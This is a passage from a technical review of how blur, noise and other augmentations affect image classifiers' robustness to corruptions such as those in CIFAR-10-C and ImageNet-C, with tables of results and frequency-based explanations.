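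Those three patterns have 1.6, 8 and 16 cycles across an image 32 pixels wide. Contrast falls to half at $f = 0.187/\sigma$, or six cycles across the image when $\sigma = 1$. Of the 1,024 wave patterns that make up each colour channel, only about 110 then keep at least half their contrast. These are the broadest patterns, and they carry most of the variation in a photograph, so a ship's hull stays visible while its mast and the texture of the water largely disappear. The half-contrast point drops to three cycles with $\sigma = 2$ and to two with $\sigma = 3$, which leaves little more than patches of colour.

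The strength of a blur depends on the size of $\sigma$ relative to the image. A blur of $\sigma = 2$ on a CIFAR-10 image is as strong as $\sigma = 14$ on an image 224 pixels wide, the usual input size for ImageNet networks.

### Early results with ImageNet networks

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four ImageNet networks on 10,000 validation images with five kinds of degradation. All four lost a lot of accuracy even under moderate Gaussian blur, while JPEG compression hurt their accuracy only at very low quality settings. In one example, a blur of $\sigma = 2$ made a network misclassify a Persian cat as a toy poodle. The blur barely changed the first layer's responses but considerably changed those of the last convolutional layer.

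Dodge and Karam left open whether training on degraded images would help. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) tried it with VGG-16, a network already trained on sharp ImageNet photographs. They continued its training for three passes through the training set, using different mixtures of sharp and blurred images. The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The defocus radii are in pixels, for images whose shorter side is 384 pixels.

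| Test images | Original network | Sharp and four strengths of defocus | Only defocus of radius 8 | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.88% | 90.59% | 16.10% | 90.56% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.48% | 89.44% | 67.03% | 87.79% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 60.97% | 87.01% | 88.43% | 82.36% |
| Camera shake | 69.02% | 80.78% | 60.52% | 88.84% |
| Horizontal motion | 83.32% | 80.66% | 28.02% | 88.52% |

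The strongest defocus blur lowered the original network's accuracy by 29.9 points. Training on that blur alone recovered 27.5 of them, so lost information explains only about 2.5 points. Nearly all the rest came from the mismatch between training and test images. The mixed training recovered almost as much and lowered accuracy on sharp images by 0.3 points.

Deblurring the images first is also possible, but much slower. When Vasiljevic and colleagues gave a deblurring program the exact blur to undo, the original network reached 87.00% accuracy on a subset of the strongly defocused images, but the program took about four minutes per image. The network with mixed training reached 87.15% on the same images without deblurring.

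Training on one kind of blur helps with some other kinds but not all. Training on camera shake, which follows random paths, raised accuracy on both defocus and horizontal motion. Training on defocus helped with camera shake but slightly reduced accuracy on horizontal motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that this is because defocus removes detail in every direction, while straight motion removes it in only one. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from these experiments that training on one type of blur is not enough to generalise to others. The table supports this conclusion for defocus and straight motion, but training on camera shake did generalise well.

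Training on blurred images reduced performance on sharp images more in a task that depends more on fine detail. Vasiljevic and colleagues also trained a network to label every pixel of a picture with the object it belongs to. Adding blurred images to the training raised its score on the strongest blur from 23.1% to 43.0%, but lowered its score on sharp images from 70.0% to 68.2%.

### How many of the images need to be blurred?

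In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the blur and the share of training images blurred. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, using $\sigma$ = 0.5, 1 or 2 and nine shares from 0% to 100%, and repeated each setting ten times. Then they tested each network on sharp images and on images with the same blur as in training.

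Without blurred training images, the network classified about 20% of test images blurred with $\sigma = 2$ correctly. Blurring 10% to 20% of the training set raised this to over 80%, and brought accuracy on the two weaker blurs to about 90%. The network's average penalty on blurred images fell most sharply when the first 5% of the training set, or 2,250 photographs, was blurred. Accuracy changed little once the blurred share passed about 10%.

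On sharp test images, training with $\sigma = 0.5$ left accuracy at around 92%. For the two stronger blurs, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues write that accuracies "drop around 20%" as the share of blurred training images rises, which could mean a fall of 20 points or to 20%.

A similar experiment suggests that the fall can be very large when every image is blurred. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025) also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with blur of up to $\sigma = 2$, and tested it on all of CIFAR-10-C. The table converts the paper's error rates to accuracies.

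| Training images | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Corruption gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sharp | 94.57% | 75.40% | 19.17 points |
| 20% blurred throughout | 93.82% | 81.98% | 11.84 points |
| Blurred first, then mostly sharp | 93.37% | 82.42% | 10.95 points |
| Sharp first, then mostly blurred | 85.05% | 64.02% | 21.03 points |
| 100% blurred throughout | 32.33% | 31.84% | 0.49 points |

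Blurring a fifth of the training images raised accuracy on corrupted images by 6.6 points and lowered it on clean ones by 0.75. Blurring all of them almost closed the gap between the two accuracies, but only because both became very low.

The last row is further evidence that Geiping and colleagues used a milder blur than the nominal $\sigma$ of 3, since their network lost little accuracy on sharp images.

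### Does it help to start blurred and sharpen later?

Raj and Gandhi's own method, in the third row, imitates the way an infant's eyesight improves. Training begins with 13 passes at $\sigma = 2$, continues with 27 at $\sigma = 1$ and ends with 160 passes over mainly sharp images. To stop the network from forgetting blurred images, the program keeps drawing the earlier blur levels in proportion to the number of passes they had. In the last stage, that makes the chance of a blurred image

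$$\frac{13 + 27}{13 + 27 + 160} = 20\%$$

For most of its training, this network therefore saw the same share of blurred images as the network in the second row. Over the whole run it saw more of them, about 36% of its images. Its advantage on corrupted images was only 0.44 points, and in a separate set of three runs the same method averaged 81.22%, 1.2 points lower than in the table. The order of the images may help a little, but this comparison does not establish that.

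Other experiments show that blurred images have to remain in training for the benefit to last. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, compared several training schedules using AlexNet and about 40,000 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes. When they blurred half of every batch with $\sigma = 4$, on images 224 pixels wide, the network recognized images across a wide range of blur about as well as people did. A network that started with blurred images and finished with 20 passes over sharp ones was barely better on blurred images than one trained only on sharp ones. A network trained only on blurred images did well only near the blur strength used in training. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning

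* describes earlier work by Avberšek and colleagues in which the benefits also lasted only as long as blurred images remained in training.

Yoshihara and colleagues also tested whether a network that learns to recognise blurred images of some classes can recognise blurred images of the others. When they withheld blurred images of one of the 16 classes during training, the network recognised 19% of blurred images of that class, compared with 78% for the other classes and about 6% for guessing. When they withheld blurred images of eight classes, accuracy on blurred images of those classes fell to 5%. One likely reason is that every blurred training image then belonged to one of the other eight classes, so the network learned to treat blur as a sign of those classes. Anyone who blurs only part of a dataset should therefore spread the blur evenly over the classes.

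### Does the benefit extend to noise, compression and weather?

The most extensive test is by Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*. They trained eight convolutional networks from scratch on ImageNet with two mixtures of sharp and blurred images. In the weak mixture, 69% of the images were sharp, and most of the blurred ones had $\sigma = 1$. The strong mixture used $\sigma$ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 equally often, so 80% of its images were blurred. They tested the networks on all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, including the four extras.

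The strong mixture improved accuracy on all five blurs, all four kinds of noise, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression. It did not help with contrast, saturation, spatter, brightness, fog, frost or snow. The weak mixture brought smaller gains.

Two later experiments found that training on blurred images helped less with noisy ones. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) continued training an existing vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, on 10,000 blurred photographs. Accuracy on strongly blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%, but accuracy on noisy and clean images hardly changed.

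In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that gradually became sharper, more colourful and richer in faint contrasts, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. They also trained a network with each change alone. Blur alone helped with blurred images, especially motion and defocus blur, and with JPEG compression, but it helped little with noise and weather. Their simulation of contrast sensitivity, which removes the weakest wave patterns in an image whatever their width, contributed most to robustness overall.

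| Experiment | Blurred test images | Noise | Weather and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Tong, strong mixture | Better on all five types | Better on all four types | No improvement |
| Raj and Gandhi, blurred first | Better, including defocus and frosted glass | Better, including Gaussian and impulse noise | Better on snow and frost, worse on brightness and contrast |
| Lu and colleagues, blur alone | Better, especially motion and defocus | Little effect | Little effect on weather |
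| Gao and colleagues | Better on Gaussian blur | Little or no effect | Not tested |

The difference may lie in how long and how heavily the networks trained on blur. Jang and Tong included blurred images in all 70 passes through the training set, and Raj and Gandhi kept a fifth of the images blurred to the end of training. Lu and colleagues reduced the blur as training went on, and Gao and colleagues made at most ten passes over a small set of images. The type of network is a less likely explanation, because Jang and Tong also trained three vision transformers on blurred images and found better overall accuracy on ImageNet-C. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied only the duration of blur while measuring accuracy on noise.

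Networks that coped well with blur still struggled with other altered images. Yoshihara and colleagues tested them on images that contained only fine detail, which people can often still recognise, and on images with alternate squares greyed out. Mixed blur training helped little with the fine-detail images and not at all with the partly hidden ones. This suggests that the networks had learned to use both broad and fine patterns, but not to piece an object together from its visible parts.

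### When is blur training practice for the test?

When training and test images have the same blur, any gain clearly comes from practice on that blur. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues reported a rise from 20% to over 80% under this condition, and Gao and colleagues reported a ten-point gain on Gaussian blur. Such results are useful to someone who expects that blur in real use, but they don't show that the network can handle anything unfamiliar.

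The evidence from CIFAR-10-C, where four of the 15 test corruptions are blurs, is less clear-cut. The benchmark's rules allow training on Gaussian blur, and Raj and Gandhi see no conflict in it, but Gaussian blur is nearly the same as defocus blur, one of the four. Defocus spreads each point of light over a disc, and a disc of radius $r$ has a standard deviation of $r/2$ along each axis. Defocus blur with a radius of 8 should therefore resemble Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 4$. The results of Vasiljevic and colleagues confirm this, as their original network scored 60.97% on that defocus blur and 62.38% on that Gaussian blur. If training on Gaussian blur raises the score on defocus blur, the gain therefore comes more from practice on nearly the same corruption than from generalisation.

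*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines two corruptions as overlapping if networks that are robust to one also tend to be robust to the other. The more a test corruption overlaps with the training blur, the less a gain on it demonstrates robustness to unfamiliar images. Motion, zoom and frosted-glass blur probably overlap partly with the training blur, since they also remove fine detail but smear the image in different patterns.

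The gains on noise in the experiments by Jang and Tong and by Raj and Gandhi do count as generalisation, because noise adds fine variation where blur removes it, and a blurred training image contains nothing that looks like grain. The gains on snow and frost in Raj and Gandhi's experiments also count. Researchers can show such gains separately by reporting the average over the 11 test corruptions that are not blurs next to the usual average over all 15.

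### Choosing the strength and the share

A reasonable starting point for small images is to blur 10% to 20% of them throughout training, with a new selection from every class on each pass. The blur strengths should cover the range the network will encounter. When Vasiljevic and colleagues trained on sharp images mixed with defocus blur of radius 4 only, accuracy on radius 8 rose from 61% to just 67%, whereas the mixture of four strengths raised it to 87%. Improving accuracy on noise as well may require a larger share of blurred images, as in Jang and Tong's strong mixture.

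Blur strengths taken from another study need to be rescaled to the width of the images. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues took their two stronger blurs from Yoshihara and colleagues and halved them. But CIFAR-10 images are only a seventh as wide as those in the earlier study, so the blur was still 3.5 times as strong relative to image width.

Stronger blur soon does more harm than good. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, Raj and Gandhi raised the initial $\sigma$ from 4 to 8 and then to 16. The error rate on clean images rose from 14.2% to 15.2% and then 17.5%, compared with 13.1% for training on sharp images, while the error rate on corrupted images changed less. On CIFAR-10, lengthening the blurred phase from 5% to 40% of training lowered the corrupted error from 19% to 17.3%, with little further benefit after 30%, but raised the clean error to 9.0%.

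Whether a trade is worthwhile depends on how often corrupted images occur in use. Suppose a share $p$ of them resemble the benchmark's corruptions. If blur training adds $g$ points on corrupted images and costs $k$ points on clean ones, overall accuracy improves when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{k}{g+k}$$

Training the ResNet-18 with 20% blurred images gained $g = 6.58$ points on corrupted images and lost $k = 0.75$ points on clean ones, so it raises overall accuracy once more than about 10% of the test images are corrupted. For a ResNet-50 on the 100-class ImageNet, Raj and Gandhi's method gained only 2.8 points on corrupted images and lost 5.0 on clean ones, so it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 64% of the test images were corrupted.

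CIFAR-10-C has four extra corruptions for validation. Gaussian blur is of little use for this once the model has trained on it, but testing on the other three (speckle noise, spatter and saturation) can still show whether the benefit extends beyond blur.

The first sign of too much blurring is that accuracy on sharp images keeps falling after accuracy on corrupted images has levelled off. The corruption gap is a poor warning sign, since it fell to half a point when Raj and Gandhi blurred every training image. A clearer sign is that the network does better on strong blur than on mild blur. After Vasiljevic and colleagues trained VGG-16 only on defocus blur of radius 8, it scored 88% at that strength, 67% at radius 4 and 16% on sharp photographs.

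## Why does an augmentation help with some corruptions and not with others?

An augmentation mostly helps with corruptions that damage images in a similar way. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the training images raised accuracy on noisy test images by about 25 percentage points and lowered it on foggy and low-contrast ones by about 22. There are two main explanations. The first is that an augmentation makes the network rely less on fine detail (high frequencies) or on broad shapes (low frequencies), which helps if a corruption damages the part it now relies on less. The second is that a network classifies corrupted images well if at least a few of its training images looked similar to them. The frequency explanation accounts for much of what noise training does but fails for fog, and the similarity explanation accounts for several of the results that frequency does not.

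### How to map a network's sensitivity to each frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed the frequency explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They first measured which wave patterns each corruption changes. Subtracting a clean image $X$ from its corrupted version $C(X)$ leaves only the change, and a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ splits that change into wave patterns. The average strength of the change at frequency $(i,j)$ is

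$$S_C(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\,\big|\mathcal{F}\big(C(X)-X\big)[i,j]\big|\,\Big]$$

Gaussian noise is about equally strong at every frequency, but photographs vary mostly at low frequencies, so noise counts as a high-frequency corruption by comparison. Many blurs also change mainly high frequencies, because they remove fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) repeats the calculation for fog on a logarithmic scale, which also makes fog's much weaker effect on fine detail visible.

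A Fourier sensitivity map, or heat map, shows how much a network's accuracy suffers from a disturbance at each frequency. Yin and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 maps as follows:

1. Choose a frequency $(i,j)$ and draw a pattern of stripes $U_{i,j}$ that contains only that frequency. Scale it so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1.
2. Add the pattern to each colour channel of a test image, $\tilde X = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$, where $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$ and $v$ sets the strength.
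3. Measure the network's error rate on 1,000 test images altered in this way.
4. Colour the point $(i,j)$ on the map according to that error rate, then repeat for every other frequency. The lowest frequencies go in the centre.

They used $v = 4$, which typically changes each of a channel's 1,024 pixels by $4/\sqrt{1024} = 0.125$, an eighth of the range from black to white.

After standard training, the network's error rate was high at all frequencies except the lowest ones, near the centre of the map. Training with Gaussian noise or adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies, but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest ones.

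*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses these maps to compare pruned networks, which keep only a small part of their weights, by their average loss of accuracy at low and high frequencies on CIFAR-10.

### What noise and adversarial training change

Yin and colleagues trained several WideResNet-28-10 networks, all with flips and crops. For noise training, they added Gaussian noise with a random standard deviation of up to 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the networks' accuracies, averaged over the five severities. The 15 corruptions they used include Gaussian blur and speckle noise but not Gaussian noise or frost.

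| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 82.75% |
| Impulse noise | 54.28% | 83.08% | 68.81% |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.77% | 80.46% | 80.17% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 79.07% | 82.13% |
| Defocus blur | 84.56% | 83.71% | 83.55% |
| Motion blur | 80.79% | 77.15% | 80.45% |
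| Pixelation | 73.17% | 89.83% | 85.31% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 82.92% | 80.95% |

Noise training raised the average by 5.6 points, but that average includes a gain of 29 points on impulse noise and a loss of 25 on contrast. A network that has learned to ignore faint variation as noise may also ignore the faint real detail in a low-contrast image.

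The losses from adversarial training are harder to interpret because it also lowered clean accuracy by 9 points. It lost 17 points on fog, clearly more than on clean images, but only 5 on contrast. It may do more harm when the contrast change is strong. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier result in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%.

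Other tests in the paper support the frequency explanation. When Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed total strength only at the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the other two. With noise at high frequencies, the other two networks did far better than the standard one.

A low-pass filter keeps a central block of 15 by 15 frequencies and removes the rest before the network receives the image, so the network cannot use the finest detail. Compared with standard training, training with this filter raised accuracy by 31 points on frosted glass blur and 18 on pixelation, but lowered it by 8 on fog and 13 on contrast. A high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, especially on those that affect high frequencies.

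The low-pass filter results also show that the frequencies a corruption affects do not alone determine which kind of training helps. Shot, impulse and speckle noise all affect mainly fine detail, as do defocus and motion blur. On the three types of noise, the filter raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 24.9 for noise training. The filter removes about 78% of the energy of noise spread evenly across frequencies, so noise training must teach a network more than to ignore fine detail. On defocus and motion blur, the filter raised accuracy by 6 and 5 points, while noise training slightly lowered it.

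### A failed attempt to prepare a network for fog

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency disturbances should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", which is random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency:

$$\text{fog noise} = \sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j}, \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

Each $\sigma_{i,j}$ was chosen to match the measured strength of fog at that frequency. The training made the network less sensitive to low-frequency stripes, but accuracy on actual fog fell at every severity.

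| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.06% | 94.84% | 93.95% | 90.72% | 74.29% |
| Training with fog noise | 90.90% | 87.26% | 81.20% | 71.75% | 46.26% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of the information in photographs is at low frequencies. In their ImageNet experiments, networks reached over 30% accuracy on images filtered until only simple blobs of colour remained. Other networks reached 50% using fine detail that people can hardly see, but accuracy dropped much faster as low frequencies were removed than as high ones were.

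Another likely reason is that the spectrum leaves out an important part of what a corruption does. It records the strength of each wave pattern but not where the light and dark bands fall. Reduced contrast shows the problem clearly. If $m$ is the average brightness and $c < 1$ the contrast factor, then

$$C(X) = m + c\,(X-m) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(X) - X = -(1-c)(X-m)$$

Fading a photograph amounts to adding a faint negative of it, so the change has a spectrum of the same shape as the photograph's. Random noise with that spectrum would instead cover the picture with unrelated light and dark patches. Fog adds a pale haze and probably also fades the picture, so a network trained on fog noise (random noise with fog's spectrum) may have been trained on the wrong kind of change.

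### Measuring how closely an augmentation resembles a corruption

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie tested resemblance directly in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). They needed a way to compare two image alterations that work differently but look alike, so they used the features of a trained network. If $\hat f(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer for image $x$, an alteration $t$ has the average effect

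$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

The minimal sample distance is the distance from the average effect of a corruption to the closest augmentation in a large random sample:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \Big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)] \Big\|$$

Here $p_a$ and $p_c$ are the distributions of augmentations and corruptions, and $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample from $p_a$. Mintun and colleagues averaged over 100 images and 100 random versions of each corruption, and searched 100,000 augmentations for the closest one.

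Mintun and colleagues then built $2^9 = 512$ augmentation schemes, one for each subset of nine simple operations. Five of the operations move the image: two shears, two shifts and a rotation. The other four change its colours: solarising, equalising, automatic contrast and posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels. For each scheme, they trained a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 and compared its errors on each corruption with the minimal sample distance.

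Spearman's rank correlation between distance and error is 1 if ordering the augmentation schemes by distance also orders them by error. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.86 for motion blur and 0.83 for defocus blur. The exceptions were brightness at 0.27, JPEG compression at 0.33 and pixelation at 0.35. The same three corruptions had the weakest correlations when the distances were calculated with VGG-19, a network of a different design.

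Mintun and colleagues suggest that the features represent brightness poorly because it already varies a lot between ordinary photographs. There may also be little error for the distance to predict, since changing the brightness lowered the standard network's accuracy by only 1.3 points in the experiment by Yin and colleagues.

Part of the correlation could come from variety, because a scheme with many operations is more likely to contain something close to any given corruption and might also improve robustness for other reasons. But individual operations also have specific effects. Adding solarising to a scheme greatly reduced its distance to impulse noise but not to motion blur, while adding horizontal shifts did the opposite. In a separate test of one operation at a time, operations that move the image clearly improved accuracy on motion blur, and those that change colour did not.

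### Why shifted copies act like blur

Some of the schemes overlay several altered copies of the same photograph. With shifted copies, every edge appears several times at slightly different positions, much as it does when a camera moves during the exposure. If two equally weighted copies are $s$ pixels apart, a striped pattern with $f$ cycles per pixel keeps this fraction of its contrast:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|1 + e^{-2\pi i f s}\right| = |\cos(\pi f s)|$$

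Overlaying two copies of an image two pixels apart preserves 95% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, but erases stripes that repeat every four pixels. The blur is imperfect because stripes that repeat every two pixels line up again and keep their full contrast. Overlaying more copies at different distances removes more of the fine detail.

Solarising inverts all pixel values above a threshold. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a threshold of 40, a value of 39 stays the same but 41 becomes 214. Two neighbouring pixels that were almost equally dark can therefore end up one dark and one bright. The result looks somewhat like impulse noise, which also scatters bright pixels over the picture, but does so at random.

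A researcher can therefore leave motion blur and impulse noise out of the training and still prepare the network for both.

### Why a few similar images are enough

The minimal sample distance depends only on the closest augmentation, however rarely it occurs. To justify this choice, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. As the share of impulse noise fell, the average training image became steadily less like the impulse-noise test images, but the error rate on those images stayed low until the share was almost zero. Networks can often memorise rare training examples, which may be why so few are needed.

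They found the same with AugMix, the augmentation that blends several altered copies of an image. They drew 100,000 AugMix alterations, ranked them by their distance to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained networks on selected subsets. About 1,000 alterations chosen at random worked as well as the full method, which produces about five million. Using only the 100 or so closest worked slightly better still. Choosing close alterations improved results by at most about one point, while choosing the most distant ones worsened them by about five.

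Including unrelated alterations therefore does little harm as long as some of the others resemble the corruption. This could be why broad augmentations help with many corruptions at once. For example, when Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment, it still raised accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, with gains of 13 points on contrast and 5 on fog. Other operations in AutoAugment, such as equalising, also change contrast, so some of its alterations probably still resembled these two corruptions.

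### Training on one corruption and testing on another

The most direct way to measure how much preparation carries over is to train on one corruption and test on another. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* does this for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Let $R^m_c$ be network $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. Network $m_1$ trains on a mixture of clean images and images with corruption $c_1$, network $m_2$ does the same with $c_2$, and a standard network trains only on clean ones. The overlapping score is

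$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}} + \frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction is the benefit on $c_2$ from training on $c_1$, divided by the benefit from training on $c_2$ itself. The second is the same with the corruptions swapped. The score is 1 if training on either corruption helps with the other as much as training on that other corruption directly, and 0 if training on one does not help with the other.

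Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially, as the frequency explanation predicts for corruptions that damage fine detail. The study also found two corruptions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One covers the edges of the picture with a single shade, and the other covers a square inside it. Three of four networks known to do well on ImageNet-C did worse than a standard network on both. The fourth, trained with AugMix, did slightly better than the standard network on covered edges and the same on covered squares.

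In a related test, Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54.28% to 90.16%, probably because the training included other kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog rose only from 89.97% to 90.61%. Fog left less room for improvement, but the final accuracy was still almost five points below the networks' average of 95.46% on clean images.

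### A second benchmark made of unfamiliar corruptions

If resemblance matters this much, augmentations that do well on CIFAR-10-C may do worse on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, CIFAR-10-C-bar. They adapted 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns, then chose the ten farthest from the original corruptions in the feature space. They set the severities so that a network trained with only default augmentation would perform about equally well on both benchmarks.

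The ten corruptions are blue-noise dots, brown noise, a checkerboard, circular motion blur, dark sparkles, bright sparkles, lines, ripples, a pinch-and-twirl distortion, and chromatic aberration, which separates the colours at edges. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection method before looking at how the augmentations performed. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates. The last column shows how much of each method's gain over default augmentation carried over to the new benchmark.

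| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | Change | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 73.0% | 72.9% | −0.1 points | – |
| AutoAugment | 80.6% | 79.0% | −1.6 points | 80% |
| AugMix | 88.9% | 84.0% | −4.9 points | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 83.0% | 76.2% | −6.8 points | 33% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square part of each image, beat AutoAugment on the original benchmark but lost to it on the new one. It kept a third of its gain on the new benchmark, all of it from one corruption, blue-noise dots, where it cut the error rate from 42.9% to 9.0%. Its average error rate on the other nine corruptions was 25.5%, compared with 25.4% for default augmentation. Blue-noise dots look rather like impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their distance measure failed to detect this similarity. AugMix's benefit is much broader, because it also lowered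 the average error rate on the other nine corruptions by about nine points.

The frequency explanation fits some of these results too. Brown noise is strongest at low frequencies, and Patch Gaussian raised the error rate on it from 27.2% to 30.1%.

The new corruptions do not seem harder in general. On the ImageNet versions of the two benchmarks, Mintun and colleagues tested five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation. Three made fewer errors on the new corruptions than on the original ones, one made about as many, and one made slightly more.

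Siedel and colleagues later found the same pattern. Accuracy with AugMix was 86.57% on CIFAR-10-C and 82.50% on CIFAR-10-C-bar, and with TrivialAugment it was 87.10% and 84.28%. Random erasing, which blanks out part of each training image, instead helped more on CIFAR-10-C-bar, raising accuracy by 7.9 points there and by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C. A likely reason is that CIFAR-10-C-bar's checkerboards and lines also hide parts of the picture, although Siedel and colleagues don't give results for each corruption.

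### Does it matter how close the altered images stay to the originals?

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) argues instead that an augmentation improves robustness in general if it produces some images very close to the originals, because this leads training to a flatter minimum. The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 partly support this. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix, which blends in complex patterns such as fractals, all produced some images close to the originals and lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to between 10.6% and 19.7%. DeepAugment and style transfer produced almost no such images and did not help noticeably.

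However, Yoo and Yoon also claim that a higher density of nearby images helps more, and their own figures don't support this. About 10% of AugMix's images fell within a small distance of the original, compared with 0.1% of PixMix's, but PixMix had the lower error rate. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produced similar shares of nearby images, but AugMix lowered the error rate on ImageNet-C by 0.03 points and DeepAugment lowered it by 12.7.

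Closeness to the original also depends only on the augmentation, so it could explain why one augmentation is better than another on average, but not why training with noise improves accuracy on impulse noise but lowers it on fog.

### Why flips and crops fail and perspective transforms succeed

Geiping and colleagues estimated how many extra clean images each augmentation is worth. On CIFAR-10-C, flips and crops lowered accuracy, while perspective transforms raised it more than any number of clean images would on the fitted curve, even though all three move parts of the picture around. Frequency and resemblance together may explain the difference, but this is an inference that Geiping and colleagues did not test.

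A flip or a crop moves pixels by whole positions. Apart from the blank border a crop can add, every wave pattern in the image keeps its full contrast, so training on these images does not push the network to rely less on fine detail. The images also do not resemble noisy, blurred or foggy ones. Horizontal shifts did help with motion blur in experiments by Mintun and colleagues, but their schemes could overlay several shifted copies, whereas a random crop produces a single shifted copy as sharp as the original.

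A perspective transform usually takes a pixel's new value from a position between the original pixels. Geiping and colleagues used bilinear resampling, which calculates a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Halfway between two pixels in a row, this is the same as averaging two copies of the image one pixel apart, so stripes with $f$ cycles per pixel keep $|\cos(\pi f)|$ of their contrast. Stripes that repeat every two pixels, the finest possible, disappear, while those that repeat every four pixels keep 71% and those that repeat every 20 keep 99%. The offset varies across the image, which leaves some areas soft and others nearly sharp.

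Perspective transforms therefore act partly as a mild blur, and their distortions also resemble those of elastic transformation. Geiping and colleagues applied perspective transforms to half of the images, and the blur-training results described earlier show that blurring a smaller share can be enough to help.

Repeating the training with nearest-neighbour resampling would test this explanation, because that method copies the closest pixel instead of averaging several. If averaging causes the benefit, most of it should disappear, especially on blurred images.

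Neither explanation accounts for the harm from flips and crops, because both suggest that such augmentations should make little difference on corrupted images.

### Which augmentations help with which corruptions

The table below shows the measured effects by type of corruption. The first three columns of results come from the experiment by Yin and colleagues and show the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with standard training. A change of at least two points counts as helping or harming, and anything smaller as neutral. The last column is less directly comparable because it gives Jang and Tong's results on ImageNet-C, for their strong mixture of sharp and blurred images. Fog and contrast share a row because both mainly affect low frequencies, although the benchmark places them in different families. Flips, crops and perspective transforms are missing because Geiping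 and colleagues give no results by corruption.

The averages hide some differences within a row. For example, most of noise training's gain on blur comes from frosted glass blur, which resembles noise because it shuffles nearby pixels. Mintun and colleagues also found that Patch Gaussian is unexpectedly close to this corruption.

| Corruption | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment | Strong blur mixture |
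|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Helps (+24.9) | Helps (+13.7) | Helps (+17.6) | Helps |
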